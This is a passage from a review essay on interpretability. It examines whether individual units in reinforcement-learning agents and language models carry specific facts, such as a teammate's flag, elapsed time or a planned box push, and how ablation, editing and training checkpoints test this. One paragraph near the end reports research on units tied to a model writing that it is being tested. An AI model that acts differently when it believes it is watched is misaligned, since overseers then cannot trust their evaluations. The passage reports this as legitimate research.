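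The same memory held much richer information, including maps of the free space in a house, but Wijmans and colleagues decoded it from all the units together. They also copied the memory of an agent that had finished a journey into a second agent, which then made the same journey far more efficiently, without the first agent's detours. This is good evidence that the agents use what they remember about the layout, but it isn't evidence of a unit for any particular room or wall.

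Later work on foraging agents has mostly continued at this level. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that one decoder could read an agent's past and future positions from its recurrent state in many arenas. The agents had also been trained to predict their position, and without that objective the decoder did no better than chance. When an agent is trained on reward alone, information useful for its task may therefore not end up in the hidden state, let alone in a single unit.

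### Units that resemble time cells

Time cells are neurons, found in the hippocampus and elsewhere, that fire at a particular moment during a delay. Ramping cells grow steadily more or less active as time passes. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, looked for both patterns in agents with 128 recurrent units each. In one task, the agent had to judge which of two stimuli had lasted longer. In another, it saw one of two stimuli and, after a delay, had to choose the one it had not seen. The researchers trained 50 agents on each task and recorded 5,000 episodes after training.

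Lin and colleagues used criteria from neuroscience to identify time cells. A unit qualified if its average activity over many trials carried more information about elapsed time than shuffled data did, and if its activity pattern was reliable from trial to trial. Time cells appeared in both tasks, although only the first required the agent to measure time. Ramping units were more common in the first task.

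Lin and colleagues then applied the criteria to untrained networks, and almost all of the units qualified as time cells. A recurrent network's activity keeps changing after an input arrives, so a unit's average activity tends to vary over a delay, which is enough to meet the criteria for a time cell. None of the untrained units qualified as ramping cells, so ramping cells seem to depend on learning.

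Two more results make it doubtful that the agents use these units to track time. Switching off the time-cell-like units lowered performance no more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen units. When the agents could walk around during the delay, the units still appeared to be tuned to time, but they encoded only location to a statistically significant degree. If an agent walks a similar route on every trial, elapsed time and location are correlated, so a unit that tracks one will seem to track the other. The same problem could affect a flag unit if, for example, an agent usually stands in a certain part of the map while its teammate carries the flag.

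The follow-up work supports the view that the starting network matters a great deal. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pick the longest of three stimuli. Their recurrent layer was a state space model, in which each unit's state rotates at its own speed, like the hand of a clock. A slow unit may peak once during the delay and look like a time cell, or complete only half a turn and look like a ramping cell. After training, 21.0 percent of units counted as time cells and 61.8 percent as ramping cells.

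The sequence of peaks was already there before training when the starting speeds were carefully chosen. When the starting values were random, no orderly sequence appeared even after long training, but the agents were about as accurate. So time-cell-like units can exist without any learning, and a network doesn't need them to learn a timing task. These results cast less doubt on the teammate-flag unit, because single-unit selectivity for that fact appeared late in training. But Lin and colleagues' control is easy to run, and it would strengthen any claim about a selective unit.

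### The clearest units and the missing totals

Published examples can make selective units seem more common than they are. If a team trains ten agents with 128 units each and checks every unit against 20 facts, it tests 25,600 combinations of unit and fact. If one combination in 5,000 is a clear match, the team will have about five examples to put in a figure, although half of the agents may contain none. A team that finds no clear match may not report its search.

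Many studies show examples of selective units without reporting how many units were selective. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), a study of agents in a maze, illustrates spatial tuning with "selected units", as its caption calls them. Jiang and colleagues present five "representative" Blackjack units out of the 64 in the layer. They also analysed only units that were on in more than 5 percent of the sampled states, which could make selective units seem rarer than they are, because a perfect detector of a rare event would be excluded.

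*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to report whether a cloud of dots on a screen was moving left or right. Some of the dots jumped at random, so an agent did better if it added up the evidence over several frames. One figure shows a unit whose activity rises faster when the motion is clearer, as it does in neurons of the monkey's parietal cortex.

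Wispinski and colleagues found a significant relationship of this kind in 72.9 percent of the units in the recurrent layer, so the pictured unit is typical of the network, and many other units track the same signal. The pattern recurred in agents that differed only in their random starting weights. This is nearly the opposite of the Capture the Flag finding, in which Jaderberg and colleagues singled out four units. A picture of one unit is therefore not enough to conclude that the network stores the variable in that unit.

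Researchers can also build selectivity into an agent. In *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) made each agent choose its actions based on human-understandable concepts. They could then change a concept during play and test whether the agents were coordinating. But the designers chose the concepts, so such agents aren't evidence that training produces concept-like units without help.

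### Value and task state in language models

Much of the recent work studies large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning can be applied to them by treating each token as an action and rewarding a correct final answer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for units that track how well an answer is going, mainly in Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

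Xu and colleagues define the value of a half-finished answer as the probability that the language model will finish it correctly. They trained a small two-layer network to predict this value from all the units in one layer of the model, then removed the units it weighted least. Predictions hardly worsened when less than 1 percent of the units were left, and they call these remaining units "value neurons". They also describe "dopamine neurons", which track changes in value, such as a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 after one paragraph of an answer. For example, unit 1517 in the fifth layer peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

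The selected units carry a modest value signal. Before a model had written any of its answer, they predicted success with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems. Question length alone gave an average of 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the selected units on both sets. At this stage the units may partly reflect simple signs of a question's difficulty. At the end of an answer, the area was mostly above 0.8.

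Xu and colleagues also set the top 1 percent of value units in a layer to zero. In the fifth layer of one model, this cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2 to 1.2 percent, while zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.4 percent. Reasoning may depend on the value signal, or removing these units may disrupt almost anything the model does. Xu and colleagues raise the second possibility because some units in these models have unusually large activations and may be among those they selected.

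The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by testing simple factual recall, which barely changed. However, they ran this test on the second layer, where the damage to mathematical performance was about half as large. Long chains of reasoning also give a small disturbance more chances to cause an error than a short factual answer does. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, which seems right. Their predictor uses a non-linear network to combine the activity of a group of units, so the result supports a sparse code for value rather than a single unit that carries it.

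Reinforcement learning may not be what creates these signals. Xu and colleagues found value units in ordinary instruction-following models as well. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had earlier found a signal for changes in expected reward in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2024). *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested a language-model agent that had to keep track of a hidden counter. In short episodes, a probe could partly read the counter before any reinforcement learning, and about as well after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

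A probe may also succeed by piecing together a fact from observations that the model has only stored. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests for this by fitting a second linear predictor to the visible features of a game instead of the model's hidden states. This predictor recovered the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. However, it predicted the opponent's type only at chance, while the probe predicted it well, so the model had apparently inferred the type. The same comparison would be useful for the flag units, because a simple predictor given only the on-screen display might match their accuracy.

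### Why many researchers now study directions

A direction is a combination of changes across many units. Suppose that closing a robot's gripper adds 3 to one unit and 4 to another, and that a slipping object adds 3 to the first and subtracts 4 from the second. The first unit's activation changes by the same amount in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. But a feature that adds 3 times the first activation to 4 times the second rises by 25 when the gripper closes and falls by 7 when the object slips. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) avoids analysing units one at a time on the grounds that a robot's control network represents far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes several quantities and each quantity is spread over several units.

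Researchers usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a set of features and rebuilds each activation pattern from a few of them. Because only a few features are active at a time, each is more likely to represent something specific. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It has 2,048 features, uses at most 64 at a time, and is meant to find patterns associated with success or failure.

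Studying features instead of units doesn't remove the problems of labelling and measurement. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores the features of game-playing agents by precision and by how many of a concept's cases they cover, which guards against errors like the butterfly detector that missed most butterflies. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports a feature that is active mostly on mentions of trust. This feature did not activate at all on the prompt for the prisoner's dilemma, although it might be expected to matter in a game where two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other.

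The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still cites evidence of selective single units. In work by Gurnee and colleagues, the early layers of language models mostly contained units with mixed responses, while some units in the middle layers responded to one broad feature of the context, such as the programming language of a text.

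## What happens when units are altered

A unit can track the teammate's flag accurately without affecting the agent's behavior. For example, if all of the unit's outgoing connections had weights close to zero, it would still pass any test of selectivity, but the agent would play the same way without it. To find out whether a unit affects behavior, researchers change only that unit's activation and observe what the agent does.

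### Ablation, editing and three ways to be misled

Ablation switches a unit off or holds it at a fixed value, which tests whether the network's behaviour depends on the unit's signal. Editing gives the unit the value it would have in a different situation, which tests whether the signal is enough to produce the matching behaviour. For the flag unit, ablation would remove the signal when the teammate has the flag, and editing could supply it when the teammate does not have the flag.

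Redundancy can hide a unit's role. Suppose two units each rise from 0 to 1 when the teammate takes the flag, and the agent turns back to its base if their sum exceeds 0.5. With one unit set to 0, the sum still reaches 1 and the agent still turns back, so ablating either unit alone has no effect even though the agent uses both. Ablating units in groups can reveal such roles.

The replacement value can also affect the result. Suppose a unit's activation is near 0.9 when the teammate has the flag and near −0.8 otherwise, and the teammate has the flag in 20 percent of steps. The unit's mean activation is −0.46, a value it almost never takes. If a researcher fixes the unit at that value, the agent may play badly because the rest of the network receives an unfamiliar input, rather than because it has lost the information.

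In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than setting them to zero in networks that classify small photographs. This is probably because those units output zero whenever their summed input is negative, so zero is an ordinary value for them. The output of an LSTM unit can be positive or negative, so zero doesn't necessarily mean "off". Resampling, which replaces a unit's activation with one it actually had at another moment, is safer.

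Finally, a unit may carry more than one variable. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes removing 10 or 25 percent of the filters in single layers of an image classifier. Accuracy fell far more than average on some classes and improved on others. In the Capture the Flag agent, a unit that tracked the flag might also help the agent navigate. If removing that unit made the agent get lost, it would stop following its teammate, and an observer could easily mistake this for an effect of losing the flag signal.

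### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

Morcos, who also co-wrote the Capture the Flag paper, and his colleagues tested whether three image classifiers depended most on their most selective units. They ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index, the same ratio of mean activations that made the butterfly unit look like a detector.

In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when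 they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes. They suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may mislead researchers.

Earlier work had measured the damage as an average over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured each class separately, using AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percent. An average can hide such losses because, with 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers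 the average by only 0.06 points.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss in the worst-hit of the 365 classes, because it would produce gains about as large as the losses, and Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains. The damaged classes also matched what the units responded to. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone reduced accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percent. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger losses.

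The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it reduces overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the damage to particular classes well. Recognising a class usually depended on several units. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percent on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 percent, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

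In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), researchers added a term to the training objective to make units in chosen layers more selective, then measured accuracy on test images. As the title indicates, they concluded that selectivity was harmful. This kind of experiment can show whether a network would do better with less selective units, but not whether a finished network depends on a particular selective unit.

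An agent without its teammate-flag unit might win nearly as many games but play badly in the few seconds when it matters whether a teammate has the flag. A researcher who recorded only wins would probably conclude that the unit was unimportant.

### A maze agent redirected by one activation

In an artificial agent, researchers can predict which action an edit to its units should produce, then check whether the agent takes it. This is a stronger test than checking whether the edit impairs the agent's performance. An early example is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), in which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that another group had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

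The network is convolutional, and each filter in a layer produces a channel, a grid of units that cover different parts of the image. The layer the researchers examined has 128 channels of 16 by 16 units, or 32,768 activations. By looking at the channels, they found 11 that were active at the cheese's location.

They then ran a resampling experiment in 200 mazes, replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. They checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. This action changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze. It still changed in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also affect behaviour in some way unrelated to the cheese's location.

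A smaller comparison included 11 random channels as a control. Resampling the cheese channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent over all free squares in 30 mazes when the cheese was in a random place, and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. Resampling the random channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 percent, respectively. The cheese's location therefore mattered only for the cheese channels, but much of their effect remained when the location was unchanged.

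In the best-known experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one cheese channel to +5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They chose the value by trying several on one maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the corner.

The success score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step towards the target, so an agent that takes each correct step with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7 on a path of any length. In medium-sized mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. This is a clear case of redundancy, since many units carry related information, though a single one can still influence the agent.

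Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers calculated how the presence of cheese changed the whole layer's activations. Subtracting this change from the activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A test of the flag unit would therefore need to switch it both off and on.

### Editing the plans of a Sokoban agent

The most detailed interventions on a game-playing agent come from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether an agent without a built-in model of the game had learned to plan its moves.

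The agent has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is an 8 by 8 grid that matches the board, so each layer has 32 units for every square. The agent had trained on 250 million moves.

The researchers looked for two concepts, both defined separately for each square:

- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.
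- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

Both concepts concern the agent's own future actions, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to predict which of the five answers applied to a square from the 32 activations there. The answer for most squares is "never", so they scored the probes by macro F1, which combines precision and hit rate for each answer and weights the five answers equally. The probes scored far higher than similar probes given the visible board instead of the agent's memory. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely improved the scores, which suggests that the agent stores the information about each square in the activations at that square.

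A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer. Bush and colleagues used these lists as directions for editing. To mark a square as "never", for example, they added the "never" weights to the 32 activations at that square:

new activations = old activations + weights for the chosen answer

The researchers tested these edits on levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set of levels, the agent could take either route to walk to the boxes, and in the other, it could take either route to push the last box to its target. The researchers marked squares on the short route as "never" and added one direction at the start of the long route. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make 200.

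An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers had marked only the first step of that route, so the agent had to work out most of it itself. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar overall size. The table gives the average success rates for five trained and five random probes.

| Layer edited | Long walking route, trained probes | Long walking route, random probes | Long box route, trained probes | Long box route, random probes |
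|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often. For the walking route in layer 3, they succeeded in 27.8 percent of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route is apparently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The strongest evidence is therefore the box route in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded about 20 times as often as the random ones.

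Each edit acts on a direction across channels, not on a single unit, and changes up to 32 activations at a square. Bush and colleagues don't report how much any one channel contributes. The results show that the agent uses information about its future moves, but not that a "push this box left" unit exists.

### From directions to single channels

Later work on the same type of agent studied components closer to single units. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected by hand all 96 channels of a separately trained network with the same design. They found that many could be read directly, without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box at that square to the right.

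They classified 59 channels as path channels, which hold the planned movements of the boxes or the agent. The other 37 include channels for the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 that they couldn't interpret. To test this classification, they erased what each channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recalculate it from the current image and the remaining channels. This removes longer-term information while keeping activations close to those in normal play.

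Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. There are more path channels than other channels, so the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3 percent.

Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to try to make the agent take a different action, and counted successes over 10,000 moves. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for probe directions. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. They argue that probes give some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The large gap for agent movement supports this, but the gap for boxes is small relative to its uncertainty. Their highest score, 99.7 percent, came from channels that hold the next action just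 before the network outputs it, but these are so close to the output that editing them shows little about planning.

A single unit in a path channel has a clear meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". In one level, the researchers forced the normally negative activations at a few wall squares to be positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They found similar channels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

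These units still differ from the flag units in two ways. Between three and six channels, rather than a single unit, represent a planned push in each direction. Each unit also represents an action the agent plans to take at one place on the board, while the teammate-flag unit represents something another player has done, wherever that player is on the map.

### Changing what a probe reads and what a model writes

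Altering units can succeed by one measure and largely fail by another. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) studied language models that had to sort 60 statements from a personality questionnaire into the five traits they measure, such as extraversion and agreeableness. For each trait, the study ranked the statements by a unit's activation and scored the unit highly if the statements about that trait came near the top.

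Researchers raised the top 30 percent of units for one trait in Llama 3 8B, their main model, to near their normal maximum, and lowered the units for the correct trait to near their minimum. They then checked the output of a probe fitted to the same layer and the trait name that the model wrote. The probe's output switched to the trait whose units were raised in up to about 80 percent of cases. The written answer switched in up to about 50 percent of cases, and less often for most traits. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead.

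The edits used for the written answers covered the top 30 percent of units across the whole model. When Harada and Hamada edited only the layer used for the probe experiment, the written answer almost never switched to the intended trait. So an edit can change a probe's output while hardly changing the model's behaviour. The probe result is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose units that separate the traits and then pushed them in the direction a trait classifier would probably use.

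Harada and Hamada don't report editing an equal number of random units, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on selectivity. They also only tested the model on naming a trait, so the experiment doesn't show that the units affect the personality a model displays in conversation.

### A test for the teammate-flag unit

Jaderberg and colleagues could have run a similar test on the Capture the Flag agent. They would first identify the teammate-flag unit in one set of games and confirm its accuracy in another. They would then restart the game many times from saved moments and compare play with and without an edit to the unit. In the "off" condition, the teammate has the flag, but the unit receives values recorded when the teammate did not have it. The "on" condition reverses this.

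The researcher would have to hold the value at every step. An LSTM unit has an internal memory as well as an output, and this memory could restore the normal signal as soon as the edit stopped. If the unit belongs to the slow network, the edit would also have to last through several of its updates.

Two controls are essential. One is to replace the unit's value with its value from another moment when the flag status was the same, which shows how much disturbance the replacement itself causes. The other is to edit units unrelated to the flag that have similar average activation, variability and influence on later layers. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights helped predict the damage from removing it, so the control units should match the flag unit in this too.

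Total wins would be too blunt a measure. The outcomes to record are the behaviours that should depend on the fact:

- Following: how much of the carry the agent spends near the teammate with the flag.
- Defence: how long the agent stays near its own base, and how many opponents it tags there.
- Captures: how often the teammate brings the flag home and scores.
- Wasted trips: how often the agent goes to collect a flag that its teammate has already taken.

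Following might drop from 60 to 50 percent of carries, for example. Detecting that change by the usual statistical standards requires about 390 carries in each condition, which a simulated game can easily produce. If the control edits change little, the effect of the edits could then be interpreted in several ways.

| "Off" while the teammate has the flag | "On" while the teammate does not | Likely interpretation |
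|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | The agent relies on the unit |
| Little change | Behaviour changes | The unit can influence the agent, but other units also carry the fact |
| Behaviour changes | Little change | The agent needs the unit, but its signal is not enough without other evidence |
| Little change | Little change | The agent gets the fact elsewhere, or these behaviours don't depend on it |

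To separate the two explanations in the last row, the researcher would fit a probe to the remaining units during the edit. If the probe could still decode the flag status, the researcher would edit the second-best unit along with the first, then add the third, and so on until the agent's behaviour changed. The researcher might also have to cover or alter the flag display on the screen, because the agent could otherwise recover the correct status from each new image.

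## How selective units emerge over training

A selective unit in a trained agent may have been selective before training began, become selective gradually, or become selective within a few thousand games. To find out which, researchers run the same analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training, and compare the results.

### From many units to one in Capture the Flag

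Jaderberg and colleagues repeated their probe analysis on the agent at different points in training. After 45,000 of the 450,000 training games, decoding whether the teammate had the flag required a combination of units. After about 200,000 games, a single unit separated the two cases well.

Each game lasts five minutes, so 45,000 games amount to 156 days of non-stop play, 200,000 games to about 1.9 years, and the whole of training to about 4.3 years. Training took much less calendar time because 1,920 copies of the game ran in parallel. Each adjustment of the agent's weights used 3,200 steps of play, so the weights had changed about 280,000 times by the time the unit appeared. By contrast, some neurons in patients have picked up a new association within minutes.

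The probes also showed that knowledge of the agent's own base appeared first, followed by knowledge of the opponent's base and of picking up the flag. Knowledge of tagging and of the teammate's situation came later. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the early flag knowledge as immediately useful, which is a reasonable explanation for why it appeared then, but the agent also encountered some facts more often than others. It starts every game at its own base and returns there whenever an opponent tags it, so it sees that base often even if it moves at random, but it has to cross the map to see the opponent's base.

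Some of this knowledge may also need little learning. On indoor maps, the red team's base is red and the blue team's is blue, so a probe might detect a base from its colour even in an untrained network. The teammate's flag status, which became decodable later, was already decodable a tenth of the way through training. Selective units for these facts may not have appeared in the same order as the facts became decodable by probes.

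### How a unit can improve while decodability stays the same

A probe can combine many weak signals, so a fact may be easy to decode long before any single unit tracks it well. Suppose the teammate has the flag in half of all steps, and a unit's activation is higher on average in those steps but varies randomly around its average in a bell curve. Let d be the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations of the noise. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, and its accuracy is Φ(d/2). Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its mean. If d is 1, the accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69 percent.

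Adding the activations of 16 such units with independent noise makes the difference between the averages 16 times as large, but the standard deviation only √16 = 4 times as large, because the noise partly cancels out. The sum has a separation of 16/4 = 4 and an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7 percent. One unit with a separation of 4 would be just as accurate, even if the other 15 carried no information.

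Many intermediate cases give the same probe accuracy. If noise is independent across the 16 units, their combined separation is √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₆²), which equals 4 whenever the squared separations add up to 16.

| Separation of the best unit | Separation of each of the other 15 | Accuracy of the best unit alone | Accuracy of all 16 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69.1% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
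| 3 | 0.68 | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| 3.8 | 0.32 | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

In this table, the best unit passes 97 percent only when it accounts for about 88 percent of the total squared separation. If a network moved down the table at a steady pace, a researcher who recorded only whether any unit had passed 97 percent would see no change for most of the time and then a sudden success. The times of 45,000 and 200,000 games are compatible with a gradual shift over the whole interval or a quick one near its end.

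Real units are unlikely to have independent noise, because they all respond to the same images. If the noise in every pair of the 16 weak units had a correlation of 0.2, their sum would have a separation of only 2 and an accuracy of 84 percent. In that case, developing one unit with a separation of 4 would also make the fact easier to decode.

The best unit might also improve without the others losing information. If one unit reached a separation of 4 while the other 15 stayed at 1, a probe on all 16 would reach 99.7 percent accuracy, and a probe without the best unit would still reach 97.4 percent. If all the information had instead moved into the best unit, a probe without that unit would perform at chance. Jaderberg and colleagues call the result "disentangling", which suggests that the information moved. Refitting the probe without the best unit at each checkpoint would show which happened.

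### Plans in the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues saved checkpoints much more often for the Sokoban agent that plans its own moves and box pushes. They saved one every million transitions (single moves) over the first 50 million of its 250 million. At each checkpoint, they ran that version of the agent for 1,000 episodes to fit new probes and for 500 more to test them. They needed new labels each time because the labels depend on how each version plays. For example, if an early version will push a box left from a certain square but a later version takes another route, the label for that square changes from "left" to "never".

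The probe scores rose mostly early in training. After 50 million transitions, they were still somewhat lower than in the finished agent, so the representations seem to have improved slightly over the remaining four fifths of training.

Bush and colleagues compared these scores with a behavioural sign of planning. They made each version of the agent stand still for five steps before acting, which gave it extra time to compute, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved. Versions with higher probe scores gained more from the pause. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because many abilities improve together early in training. A more specific result is that the plans decoded by the probes became more accurate during the pause in the same versions that solved more levels because of it. The edits that redirected the finished agent are stronger evidence that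 it uses these plans.

The scores may also rise because the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent, which makes its future easier to predict from almost any information. An agent that has barely begun to learn may act so erratically that nothing in its memory could predict its moves far ahead. A researcher could correct for this by fitting a probe to the visible board at every checkpoint and tracking how far the probe on the agent's memory outperforms it.

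Bush and colleagues tracked directions across 32 channels during training, so their results don't show whether the information became concentrated in fewer channels. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that plans could be read from single channels, but they found this in fully trained networks.

### Chess and Hex

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learns board games by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and Monte Carlo tree search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted probes for a wide range of human chess concepts at every block of the network and at many training checkpoints. These ranged from whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to an evaluation of the whole position.

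Many concepts became decodable at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run developed very similarly, so the timing was unlikely to be a chance result of the starting weights. The probes predicted many concepts better from the network's activations than from its input, so the network was processing the board in a way relevant to those concepts.

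McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Early in training, material (the pieces each side has left) was by far the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important relatively late. This resembles the order in Capture the Flag, where simple facts close to the reward came before facts about the teammate. However, the Capture the Flag result concerns when information became decodable, and a network may contain decodable information about king safety long before its evaluation depends on it.

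These probes also combine many units. McGrath and colleagues examined single units only by measuring which input features varied with their activations, mainly in early layers. A later study of AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), used the program's training history to select complex positions and then searched for chess concepts that people don't know. It also represented each concept as a direction, and four leading grandmasters tried to learn the concepts from examples.

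*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of pieces. Its concepts were patterns taught to beginners, such as the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

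Instead of using positions from the agent's games, Lovering and colleagues built 2,500 boards for each concept. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces, then made the negative examples by scattering the pattern's own pieces. They subtracted the accuracy of a control probe, which they fitted to boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way. The shuffled boards hold the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. (They call the difference "selectivity", a different use of the word from the selectivity of a unit.)

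They also built 100 boards per concept to test whether the agent could use it. For most concepts, the agent had to play the right replies to win. Its results improved about halfway through training, and the complete program with tree search improved before the network alone did. The search could find a good reply by trying out moves, while the network encoded the pattern later. The Capture the Flag agent has no tree search, so its representation of the teammate's flag can't have arisen this way.

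### Studies that follow the same unit

Most studies of selective units in agents examine only the finished network. In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (2020), for example, 163 of 380 units in a maze network responded at the start of the maze after training with reward. About 60 percent of these responded only when the reward was on a particular side. Wispinski and colleagues found that three quarters of the units in their agents' convolutional layers were selective for a direction of motion, about the same share as in the recurrent layer. Neither result shows when the selectivity arose, and some of it can be present before training, as in Lin and colleagues' untrained networks.

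The closest examples of tracking individual units through training come from language models. A unit keeps its position in the network as the network trains, so researchers can examine the same unit at every checkpoint. *TopK Language Models* (2025) follows units this way in models where only the most active units in a layer pass on a signal. One unit gradually came to respond selectively to "work" in nearly all layers. This is a single illustrative case, and the design encourages sparse activity, so ordinary agents may behave differently.

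*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares three versions of the language model OLMo 3, whose developers trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The paper examines units that are selective for whether the model writes that someone is testing it. More units passed a fixed selectivity threshold in the final version than in the first, and the most selective ones became more selective. The final version also wrote remarks about being tested much more often, but the paper warns against treating these units as the cause of the behaviour.

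### Changes that could look like emergence

The same problem affects Capture the Flag, because checkpoints that play differently produce different data. Jaderberg and colleagues divided play into two-second clips and sorted them into 32 kinds of behaviour. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Suppose that, around 200,000 games into training, the agent usually followed a teammate who had the flag. The teammate would then be on screen for most of the time they carried it, and a unit that only responded to a nearby teammate could seem to track the flag. This can't fully explain the unit's apparent response to the flag, because the finished agent seldom follows its teammate and still has the unit, but it could make the unit appear to emerge earlier than it did.

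Changes in how often the teammate has the flag can also affect whether a unit passes the 97 percent accuracy test. For example, if the teammate has the flag in 20 percent of steps, a unit with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent has an accuracy of 95.2 percent and fails. If the teammate's share falls to 10 percent, the unit's accuracy rises to 97.1 percent and it passes, although its hit and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

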